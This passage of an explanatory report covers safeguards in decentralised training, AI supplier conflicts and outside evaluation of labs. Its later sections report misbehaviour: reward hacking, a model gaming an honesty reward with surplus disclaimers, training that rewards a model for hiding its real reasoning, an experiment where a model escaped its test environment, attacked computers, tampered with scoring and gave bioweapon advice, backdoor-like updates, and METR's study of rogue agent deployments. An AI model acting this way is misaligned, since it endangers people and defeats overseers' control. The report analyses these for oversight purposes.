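Dividing the model, as Pluralis did, makes theft harder, but a patient attacker could leave and rejoin until they had held every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes to keep changing the stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 4, for a combined factor of 12. The network can change the factors to 6 and 2 without affecting the result. An attacker who took the first stage before the change and the second stage after it would have 3 and 2,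 which multiply to 6 instead of 12, so the stolen model would not work. In tests on models with billions of parameters, 10,000 such changes did not affect performance.

Splitting the model across machines protects it from contributors more than from the organiser. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of its model itself, took part in all the others, and saved copies of every stage. No single machine held the whole model, but the company could assemble it.

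### Why a simple average fails

The training methods described so far all average the participants' updates, so any one participant can shift the result by any amount. Suppose five sites propose changing one weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20. The average is −3.2, so the weight decreases even though four of the five sites proposed increasing it. A cheater who can see the other values can choose the exact result. The other four values add up to 4, so the cheater can make the average equal any number *T* by sending 5*T* − 4.

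The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 1.0. If one of the sites that proposed 1.0 also switched to −20, the median would fall only to 0.9. Three cheaters out of the five would control it completely. Methods that limit the damage like this are called Byzantine-robust aggregation, and in general they need an honest majority.

The median also ignores honest sites whose data are unusual, because their proposals can look just like the result of a broken chip or an attack. Suppose the fifth site holds the only Swahili text in the run and proposes a change of 6.0 because the weight matters for Swahili. The average is 2.0, but the median is still 1.0, as it would be if the site had proposed 1.2. If this happens in every round, the model learns much less from the Swahili text than it should.

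As a compromise, Covenant-72B scaled each participant's whole update relative to the median size before averaging. In the single-weight example, this would shrink −20 to about −1 and make the average about 0.6, so the weight would at least move the right way. The Swahili site's 6.0 would shrink to about 1. A real update contains billions of numbers, and scaling preserves the proportions between them, so a site with unusual data, or an attacker, can still pull the model in its own direction within the limit on size.

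Pluralis mostly guarded against unreliable participants. Only the company's own machines averaged the updates, and they dropped any contributor that took too long to send its share. A contributor's software shut itself down after failing two of its last three averaging rounds, because a copy that misses too many rounds drifts away from the others. In smaller tests, training suffered when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%. These rules work well for people who want the run to succeed, but a cheater could remove the shutdown rule from its software, so Pluralis also verified contributors' software when they joined.

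### When honest work pays

Payment gives participants a reason to contribute, and also a reason to pretend to. Let *r* be the reward for a piece of work, *c* the cost of doing it, *p* the probability that the organiser detects skipped work, and *s* a deposit that a cheater forfeits. A participant who does the work earns *r* − *c*. One who skips it keeps the reward with probability 1 − *p* and loses the deposit with probability *p*, which comes to (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps* on average. Honest work pays at least as well when

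*r* − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*, which simplifies to *p*(*r* + *s*) ≥ *c*.

If a participant is paid 10 for work that costs 8 to do, and there is no deposit, the organiser has to catch 80% of skipped work to remove the incentive to cheat. A deposit of 30 reduces this to 20%, because a cheater then risks losing 40, the payment plus the deposit, to save 8. An organiser that can take deposits therefore needs to check only a small random sample.

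The condition assumes that honest work always passes the check. Suppose that the check wrongly fails 5% of honest work. With the deposit of 30, an honest participant loses 40 in one case out of 20, or 2 on average, which wipes out its profit. With a larger deposit, it would lose money on average. High deposits are therefore suitable only when the check very rarely fails honest work.

Deposits also do little to deter people who have something to gain outside the run. If a saboteur would gain 1,000 from damaging the model, even if the organiser later caught the sabotage, the deposit would have to be about 5,000 at a detection rate of 20%. Few honest volunteers would risk that much to earn a profit of 2. Leaking is even harder to deter, because copying a file need not leave any trace in the updates, so *p* is close to zero.

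### Checking generated text with TOPLOC

TOPLOC, Prime Intellect's checking method for INTELLECT-2, relies on the fact that a language model can read a text much faster than it can write one. It writes token by token, but it can process a finished text in a single pass. A check has four parts:

1. A fixed formula assigns tasks to the worker, so that it cannot choose easy ones.
2. While generating an answer, the worker's software records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens.
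3. A validator that Prime Intellect trusts runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints.
4. If they match, and the file passes several other tests, the answer goes into training. Otherwise the worker incurs a penalty and has to leave the run.

Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. The validator examined only a random sample of answers. It could check an answer up to 100 times faster than the worker had produced it, and checks usually finished within a minute. At top speed, checking a fifth of all answers would take about 0.2% of the time spent generating them. Checking a fifth would be enough in the example with the deposit of 30, provided the check always caught skipped work.

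Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow for small discrepancies. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, TOPLOC does this and still reliably detects a worker that has used a different model or run the right one at lower precision.

A worker could get around the fingerprint check by writing an answer with a small model and then running the finished text through the large one, which would produce genuine fingerprints while avoiding most of the computation. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token, because text from a smaller model contains too many tokens that the large one would rarely choose. To catch workers who cut answers short, the validators required the large model to have assigned at least a 10% probability to stopping at that point.

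These checks depend on a validator that everyone trusts, and they cover only text generation. The workers also ran the programs that scored their own answers to coding tasks. Validators checked that the reported scores fell within the permitted range, but that check alone would not detect a worker who reported a wrong answer as correct.

### Checking training with Verde

Training is harder to check than generation because no comparable shortcut exists. A validator may have to repeat 1,000 training steps to check that someone performed them correctly.

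Verde, a protocol from the start-up Gensyn, avoids this by giving the same job to at least two providers. If their results agree, the customer accepts them. If they differ, a referee compares the saved states of the two runs at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a job of 1,024 steps, about ten comparisons identify the first step on which the providers disagree. The referee then finds the first calculation that differs within that step and repeats only that calculation.

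The referee does little computation, but the customer pays for the whole job at least twice. The method also fails if all the providers agree to return the same wrong result. And it requires honest providers to get exactly the same numbers, even on different chips. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Gensyn supplies software that fixes the order of operations. This slows the computation somewhat, since chip makers normally choose whatever order runs fastest.

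### Rewarding useful updates with Gauntlet

Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, rates an update by its effect on the model, without repeating the training. A validator measures the model's prediction error on a small batch of text before and after applying the update. The more the error falls, the higher the score.

To detect copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own share of the data. The validator then compares how much an update improves the model on that share and on other text. An update trained on the assigned data should help more on that share. A copied update should help about equally on both, so chance may decide any single comparison. An update that helps more on the other text receives a negative score. A rating carries over from round to round, which makes repeated copying easier to detect.

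In each round, the validator tests only some participants this way, which limits the computation needed. It also quickly checks that every participant is active and working from the current version of the model. It then selects up to 20 updates, which all participants apply.

During the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used the updates from 16.9 of them. About 31% of submissions went unused, but this doesn't measure the amount of cheating. Covenant AI kept more participants than places so that a replacement was always ready, and the unused updates also included honest work of low quality. If all of the rejected participants had done their training, the work of at least 60 B200 chips was wasted in each round on average.

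A system that rewards lower prediction error can still miss sabotage. An update could improve the model on ordinary text while teaching it a harmful response to a rare phrase, and a small test batch would be unlikely to contain that phrase. Gauntlet also relies on a validator to decide whose work enters the model, so anyone who controlled the validator could favour some participants or let harmful updates through.

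### Why frontier labs use ownership and contracts

Frontier labs have little to gain from working with strangers because, as Epoch AI notes, they can afford more efficient data centres of their own. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), while INTELLECT-1 never had more than 112. Adding participants also brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI infers from the DiLoCo scaling laws that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held for 10,000 nodes, a run would need six times as much compute as a centralised one to reach the same performance.

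A lab also earns its income from weights that nobody else has. Most of the open runs gave each participant a full copy of the weights, which would be unacceptable for a model such as Astra. Pluralis's method avoids sharing full copies, but the model in its largest public run had fewer than 9 billion parameters.

A contract with a known supplier works much like a very large deposit. A cloud company that cheated a lab would risk a lawsuit and the loss of future orders, which could cost it far more than it saved on one job. This makes *s* in the condition above so large that even occasional checks may be enough. Owning the machines reduces the risk further, because the lab can inspect them and no separate supplier has an interest in skipping the work. An anonymous participant can leave after being caught and lose only its deposit, so an open network has to rely much more on technical checks.

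Better methods for decentralised training would not necessarily change this. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can quickly adopt any useful advance and apply it to far more chips.

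## What happens when chips, data and training tasks come from suppliers with other interests?

Contracts discourage outright cheating, but a supplier can keep to its contract and still raise its price once the lab depends on it. It may compete with the lab or work for its competitors, and it may deliver training tasks with faults that the lab discovers only after paying.

### The hold-up problem

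Suppose two cloud companies each offer a lab the same computing power for 100 a month. The lab chooses one and fits its software to that company's chips. Moving to the other company would now cost 300 in engineering work and lost time. When the lab renews for a year, the supplier can charge almost 125 a month before moving becomes cheaper, because 12 extra payments of 25 add up to 300. The supplier can charge more for the same service only because the lab has already spent money that it would lose by leaving. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

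The problem can be costly even if no supplier raises its prices. Suppose fitting the software to one kind of chip would save a lab 200, but the supplier could then charge it 300 more. A cautious lab will keep its software general and forgo the saving. A contract that fixed the later price would help both companies, but they would have to agree on it before they knew how scarce chips would be or what the next model would need.

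Data suppliers can gain the same kind of power. If a supplier's experts have spent months learning one lab's rules for grading medical answers, a new supplier's experts have to learn those rules from the beginning.

A shortage of chips can also tie a lab to a supplier. Nvidia's chips work in much the same way in any data centre, so a lab that rents them can switch suppliers without rewriting much software. But it still needs to find another company with enough chips to spare.

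### A landlord that competes with its tenant

Anthropic needed chips quickly in the spring of 2026. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. In May it rented SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX had merged with xAI in February, so Anthropic's supplier also develops Grok, a competitor to Claude.

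Difficulty working across sites may be part of why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with latency and mismatched chips when it connected the site to its other data centres. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was comfortable with the lease partly because the company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

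The contracts soon covered part of Colossus 2 as well. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), lists it both as a source of capacity for Anthropic and as the place where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that SpaceX acknowledged having to balance its own needs against its customer's. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the contracts, but preventing a host from looking at them takes technical protection such as confidential computing.

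The agreements run into 2029, but either company can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that each company had disclosed:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, mid-2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total, if the agreements run to term | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
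| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

Musk wrote on X that the short initial term of the Anthropic Colossus deal "was our request, not Anthropic's", Gizmodo reported. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that the short term lets SpaceX take the chips back if Grok needs them.

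Ninety days is a short time to replace so much capacity. Anthropic was able to move into Colossus 1 within a month because SpaceX had spare chips, but the capacity that Anthropic (2026) ordered from Google and the chip designer Broadcom in April will only start to arrive in 2027. If no other company had spare chips, SpaceX could ask for a higher price without giving notice of cancellation, because both sides would know that a cancellation would disrupt Anthropic's service. The higher monthly fee in the table is not evidence that SpaceX has done this, because it came with more capacity.

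SpaceX also has a lot to lose. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic, but SpaceX has not confirmed this. A threat by SpaceX to cancel is credible only if it could use the chips well itself or find another tenant. In November Musk said that Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts, but Anthropic has announced no such plan.

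Musk has also claimed a right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Euronews (2026) notes that the press release did not mention this condition and that nobody has confirmed it is in the contract. If it is, and SpaceX gets to decide what counts as harm, SpaceX would have a broad excuse to cut off a competitor's computing power.

### Several suppliers, long contracts and shares

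A lab's most direct protection against hold-up is to have other suppliers. Anthropic trains Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes the spread across suppliers as deliberate, but distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that already has power and permits. A lab also has to maintain software for each kind of chip, so it pays for this protection even when no supplier misbehaves.

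Having several suppliers helps less if they all have the same conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the large cloud companies might favour their own products in pricing or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Competition between the three limits what any one of them can demand, but less so when all of them are short of chips.

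A long contract fixes the terms before the lab becomes dependent on its supplier. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Google capacity it ordered that month includes about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, according to a Broadcom filing cited in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

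The drawback of such commitments is that the lab must pay even if its customers leave. Anthropic's commitments came to about $900.9 billion in November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, while its customers pay mostly for what they use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. The 90-day clause in the SpaceX agreements therefore also protects Anthropic, because it can give up the chips if demand falls.

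Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that other companies operate for it. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explains that this separates Anthropic's commitments for the buildings from those for the hardware. If Anthropic loses the use of a building in a dispute with its operator, it should then be less likely to lose the chips too.

Owning shares in a lab can bring a supplier's interests closer to the lab's. Amazon and Google, for example, were early investors in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). How much this helps depends on the size of the stake and on what the supplier is tempted to do. If a supplier that owns 10% of a lab raises its charges by 100, it gains 100 and loses only about 10 as a shareholder. If it cuts off the lab to help its own product, and the lab loses 1,000, the supplier's stake loses 100. A stake of this size may deter a supplier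 from doing the lab serious harm, but it does little to keep prices down.

Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI and owns part of it. Cape Fear Advisors estimated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Because Microsoft receives so much of this spending, the price it charges for computing largely determines how the two companies divide the income from OpenAI's products.

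### Suppliers that serve rivals

Buying a stake in a supplier can reassure the customer that buys it but alarm the supplier's other customers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that organised people to label and write training data for several labs. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. OpenAI confirmed it was ending its work with Scale, but said it had begun to do so before the deal. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

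Customers had reason to worry even if Scale kept that promise. An order for training data shows what a lab is working on. A lab that asks for 5,000 worked examples in tax law is probably trying to make its next model better at it. Scale's other customers couldn't see whether such information reached Meta, and Meta's stake gave Scale a new reason to share it. Leaving was a reasonable response to this hidden action problem, even without proof of a leak.

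#### The breach at Mercor

A shared supplier can also accidentally expose its customers' secrets. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. The code collected login credentials before the library's users discovered it and had it removed within hours.

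*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a security incident. The company said it was one of thousands affected by the attack on LiteLLM and that outside specialists were investigating. A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code. Reports that the breach exposed labs' datasets and details of their secret projects remained unconfirmed.

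Accounts of the labs' responses come mostly from the press. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports, citing WIRED, that Meta paused its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Workers who feared for their personal data also sued, and the Wall Street Journal counted at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor (Bindley, 2026).

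Neither Mercor nor the labs wanted the breach, but a supplier may spend less on security than its customers and contractors would like, because they bear part of the harm from a breach. A supplier that serves several labs is also a more attractive target, since a single break-in could reveal the plans of several competitors.

#### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a tool for writing software, was an OpenAI customer and offered its users models from OpenAI and other labs. SpaceX had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months, according to Fortune (2026), when it agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for $60 billion. It completed the purchase on 14 August.

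Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that a clause in the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and excluded future models, including Astra. Labs that fear dependence on a rival can use such a clause to reopen a contract they signed with a company that was then independent.

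OpenAI said it was ending Cursor's access to its models because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It alleged that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

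OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turns access to models into a competitive weapon. Distrust and commercial advantage both gave OpenAI a reason to leave, so the withdrawal alone doesn't show which mattered more. The damage to Cursor's users is limited because they can still connect to OpenAI's models with their own accounts.

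### Faulty training tasks

RL environments are easy to count, but their quality is hard to judge. A supplier paid per environment gains by finishing more of them, and so does a team inside a lab if its managers reward it for output. The harm from a faulty environment falls mainly on others. If the scoring program accepts a wrong answer, the model can learn to look for such loopholes, which is called reward hacking. The lab then has to correct this behaviour, and its customers may be affected by it.

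Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail what happens when environments are produced faster than they are checked. Anthropic doesn't describe how it rewards the people who build them, so readers can't tell from the account how far incentives caused the faults.

During reinforcement learning in February 2026, a model called Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It had picked up the habit in environments that did mention a reviewer. It also added too many disclaimers, to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

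By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each warning. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, set a common specification and made each environment's owner test and repair it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

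During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included scoring loopholes, broken tasks and incorrect settings. In some cases human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer.

Even careful, honest reviewers can make such mistakes. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 80 faulty environments and 180 sound ones, so a reviewer who dismisses a warning will be right more than two times out of three. A better monitor would help, but a reviewer who also has to keep a training run on schedule has another reason to dismiss the warning, which a better monitor won't remove.

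Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards or penalises it, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning and hide its real reasons for acting. Anthropic traced the problem to several incorrect settings in its software. Nobody gained from the error, so better engineering can prevent failures of this kind, and Anthropic added technical safeguards.

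#### The 80-environment experiment

Anthropic trained a model in the class of Opus, one of its large models, on 80 faulty environments to find out how such environments can affect a model. These were real environments in which a model had cheated during at least one earlier training run, or in which reviewers had found a way to cheat.

The researchers then gave the model tasks in which another AI model simulated the results of every action, so that it could not damage real systems. It came to pursue high scores strongly, even by harmful means. In the simulations it broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

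The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the extra training changed the model's behaviour. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would show more directly how much of the change came from the faults. The experiment used only environments with known weaknesses, whereas Anthropic flagged just over a tenth of its normal mix. It therefore shows what concentrated exposure can do, but doesn't estimate the harm from a few faulty environments among many sound ones.

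Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse incidents in 2026 and that the remaining faults may have contributed to those that occurred. Both fit the experiment, but they are Anthropic's judgement of its own work. The company paused higher-risk environments again for several weeks that summer, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August.

#### Checking environments that a lab buys

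Anthropic does not give separate figures for environments it built and those it bought, so readers cannot tell from the 10% whether outside suppliers do better or worse. A buyer can apply many of the same checks on delivery. It can confirm that each task has a solution, submit wrong answers to see whether the scoring program rejects them, and read a model's highest-scoring attempts for signs of cheating.

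Testing a sample can reveal that a supplier is careless, but most of the faults will remain. If 50 environments in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. On average it will include three, leaving 47 in the rest of the batch. The buyer also has to recognise the faults in the sample, which is hard if only a very capable model would find the loophole.

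Refusing to pay for faulty environments may not give the supplier enough reason to check its work. Suppose the supplier charges 1,000 per environment and could eliminate all faults by spending 300 per environment on checks. Without those checks, 10% of the environments are faulty, and the buyer detects half of the faults. The supplier then loses payment for only 5% of its environments, an average of 50 per environment, so it saves 250 per environment by skipping the checks. To make checking worthwhile, the buyer would have to impose a loss of at least 6,000, six times the price, for every fault it detects. The buyer could do this by rejecting a whole batch after finding a few faults, provided it can manage without the batch.

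## What do outside evaluators see, and what may they publish?

A third-party evaluator usually has to work with whatever the lab agrees to show it, unlike a lab that buys training tasks, which can inspect them and send back a bad batch. The evaluator may also need the lab's permission to publish its findings. These limits are separate, so an evaluator that sees only the finished product can be free to publish, while one with much more access can publish little of what it sees.

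Many of the best-documented cases involve METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews labs' safety claims.

### Five levels of access

A lab might claim that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network and would not try to without permission. An outside evaluator's access determines how much of this claim it can test.

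At the lowest level of access, the evaluator uses the public interface, as any customer would. It can test whether the product helps with an attack and whether a cleverly worded request gets around the safeguards. But if the model refuses, the evaluator learns little about whether the model is able to help. The evaluator also can't test models that the lab uses only internally, which may be more capable than those on sale.

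A version without safeguards lets the evaluator measure the model's underlying skill, which matters because safeguards can fail and a thief who stole the weights could remove them. If the model breaks into 30 of 100 test networks without safeguards and 1 of 100 with them, most of the protection comes from the safeguards. The 30 is a lower bound, since the model might do better with more time or a better harness (the software that supplies its prompts and tools). The evaluator also can't tell from this result whether the model failed on the other 70 because it lacked the skill or because it held back.

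Reading a model's reasoning can help an evaluator tell these apart. Labs often hide the chain of thought from customers, but an evaluator who can read it may find that the model recognised the exercise as a test or decided to fail. But the reasoning may be unreliable if the lab has trained the model on it, as Anthropic accidentally did in some runs. An evaluator who sees only the reasoning can't tell whether this has happened.

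Evaluators can answer that question from internal documents and staff interviews if the lab has noticed the problem. These sources also show how the lab monitors its models and what has gone wrong before. But the lab chooses which documents and staff to make available, so an evaluator may never learn of the most important evidence. Staff may also be less frank when a manager is listening.

With employee-like access, an evaluator can search for evidence itself. METR lists an early example from March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A written description of the system would probably not have revealed them, because its designers didn't know about them. Even with this access, a handful of people can read only a fraction of what a large company produces, and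 what they learn about one lab doesn't tell them how its competitors behave.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Reuters's follow-up of 15 October, the day Anthropic announced new terms, appeared on CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the subject is difficult because information that a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

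Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Evaluators named | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | METR | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second tier |

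SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, though a bank doesn't choose its inspectors.

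Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Press accounts describe these categories differently. An earlier Reuters version, in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them as grounds for redaction, while the later one describes them as off limits to METR altogether. METR can tell readers whether its conclusions depend on withheld information only if it has seen that information. Otherwise, it can only report that there is a gap.

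METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. It could write, for example, that Anthropic deleted two pages of evidence for its main conclusion and that the deletion fell outside the agreed categories. Readers would then know about the dispute but could not judge who was right. The right to object therefore works mainly by making an unjustified redaction embarrassing for Anthropic.

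OpenAI has promised a similar approach to embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the lab). The terms that OpenAI and Google accepted for a METR pilot earlier in the year allow a fuller comparison.

### The pilot with four labs

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's own safety reports. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, including their scope, which gives readers some assurance about passages they can't see. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation but could still publish an unfavourable review. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of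 the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, as well as non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR then wrote a private report for each lab, and the labs approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

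METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it highly robust against the labs' efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

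The same terms applied to all four labs, and none had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR called this an improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. Each lab could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

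A lab could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose six labs join such a project and the two with serious problems leave. The published report would then cover only the other four, and readers might take them as typical of the industry. The four labs named in the Frontier Risk Report stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left.

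METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the labs affected the report. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between labs on capabilities or safety.

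It is good practice for any evaluator to leave out claims it can't defend, but avoiding comparisons does more harm. If one lab monitored its agents much less closely than the other three, a report that described only the industry as a whole would put little pressure on that lab to improve. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it changed them to please anyone, but the omissions reduced how much readers could learn about each company.

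### A veto that Anthropic did not use

In October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

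Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report. They could check whether the conclusion followed from the claims, but not whether Anthropic had described its tests and monitoring accurately. They called the review relatively lightweight and said they expected different terms in future. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the reviewers challenged Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the level of risk was low.

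Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after feedback from Anthropic, but kept all its conclusions. The reviewers could still have softened their draft to avoid a veto, and the absence of redactions doesn't rule that out. But Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the veto, so readers could take it into account.

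### The November assessment

In its most extensive investigation of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build better models might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone had prepared for.

Anthropic shared data on its training runs and computing power, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. METR also interviewed staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this project began well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which gave it broader redaction rights than those it announced for its third tier. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether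 they depended on redacted evidence.

#### The main finding

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate, and members of its team disagreed.

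The most direct evidence is a benchmark index that Anthropic compiles. According to quotations in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this share is very uncertain. For example, if progress had gone from 10 points a year to 20, the use of AI would account for roughly 8 of the extra 10.

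Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because individual productivity is different from the progress of a whole company. For example, if researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

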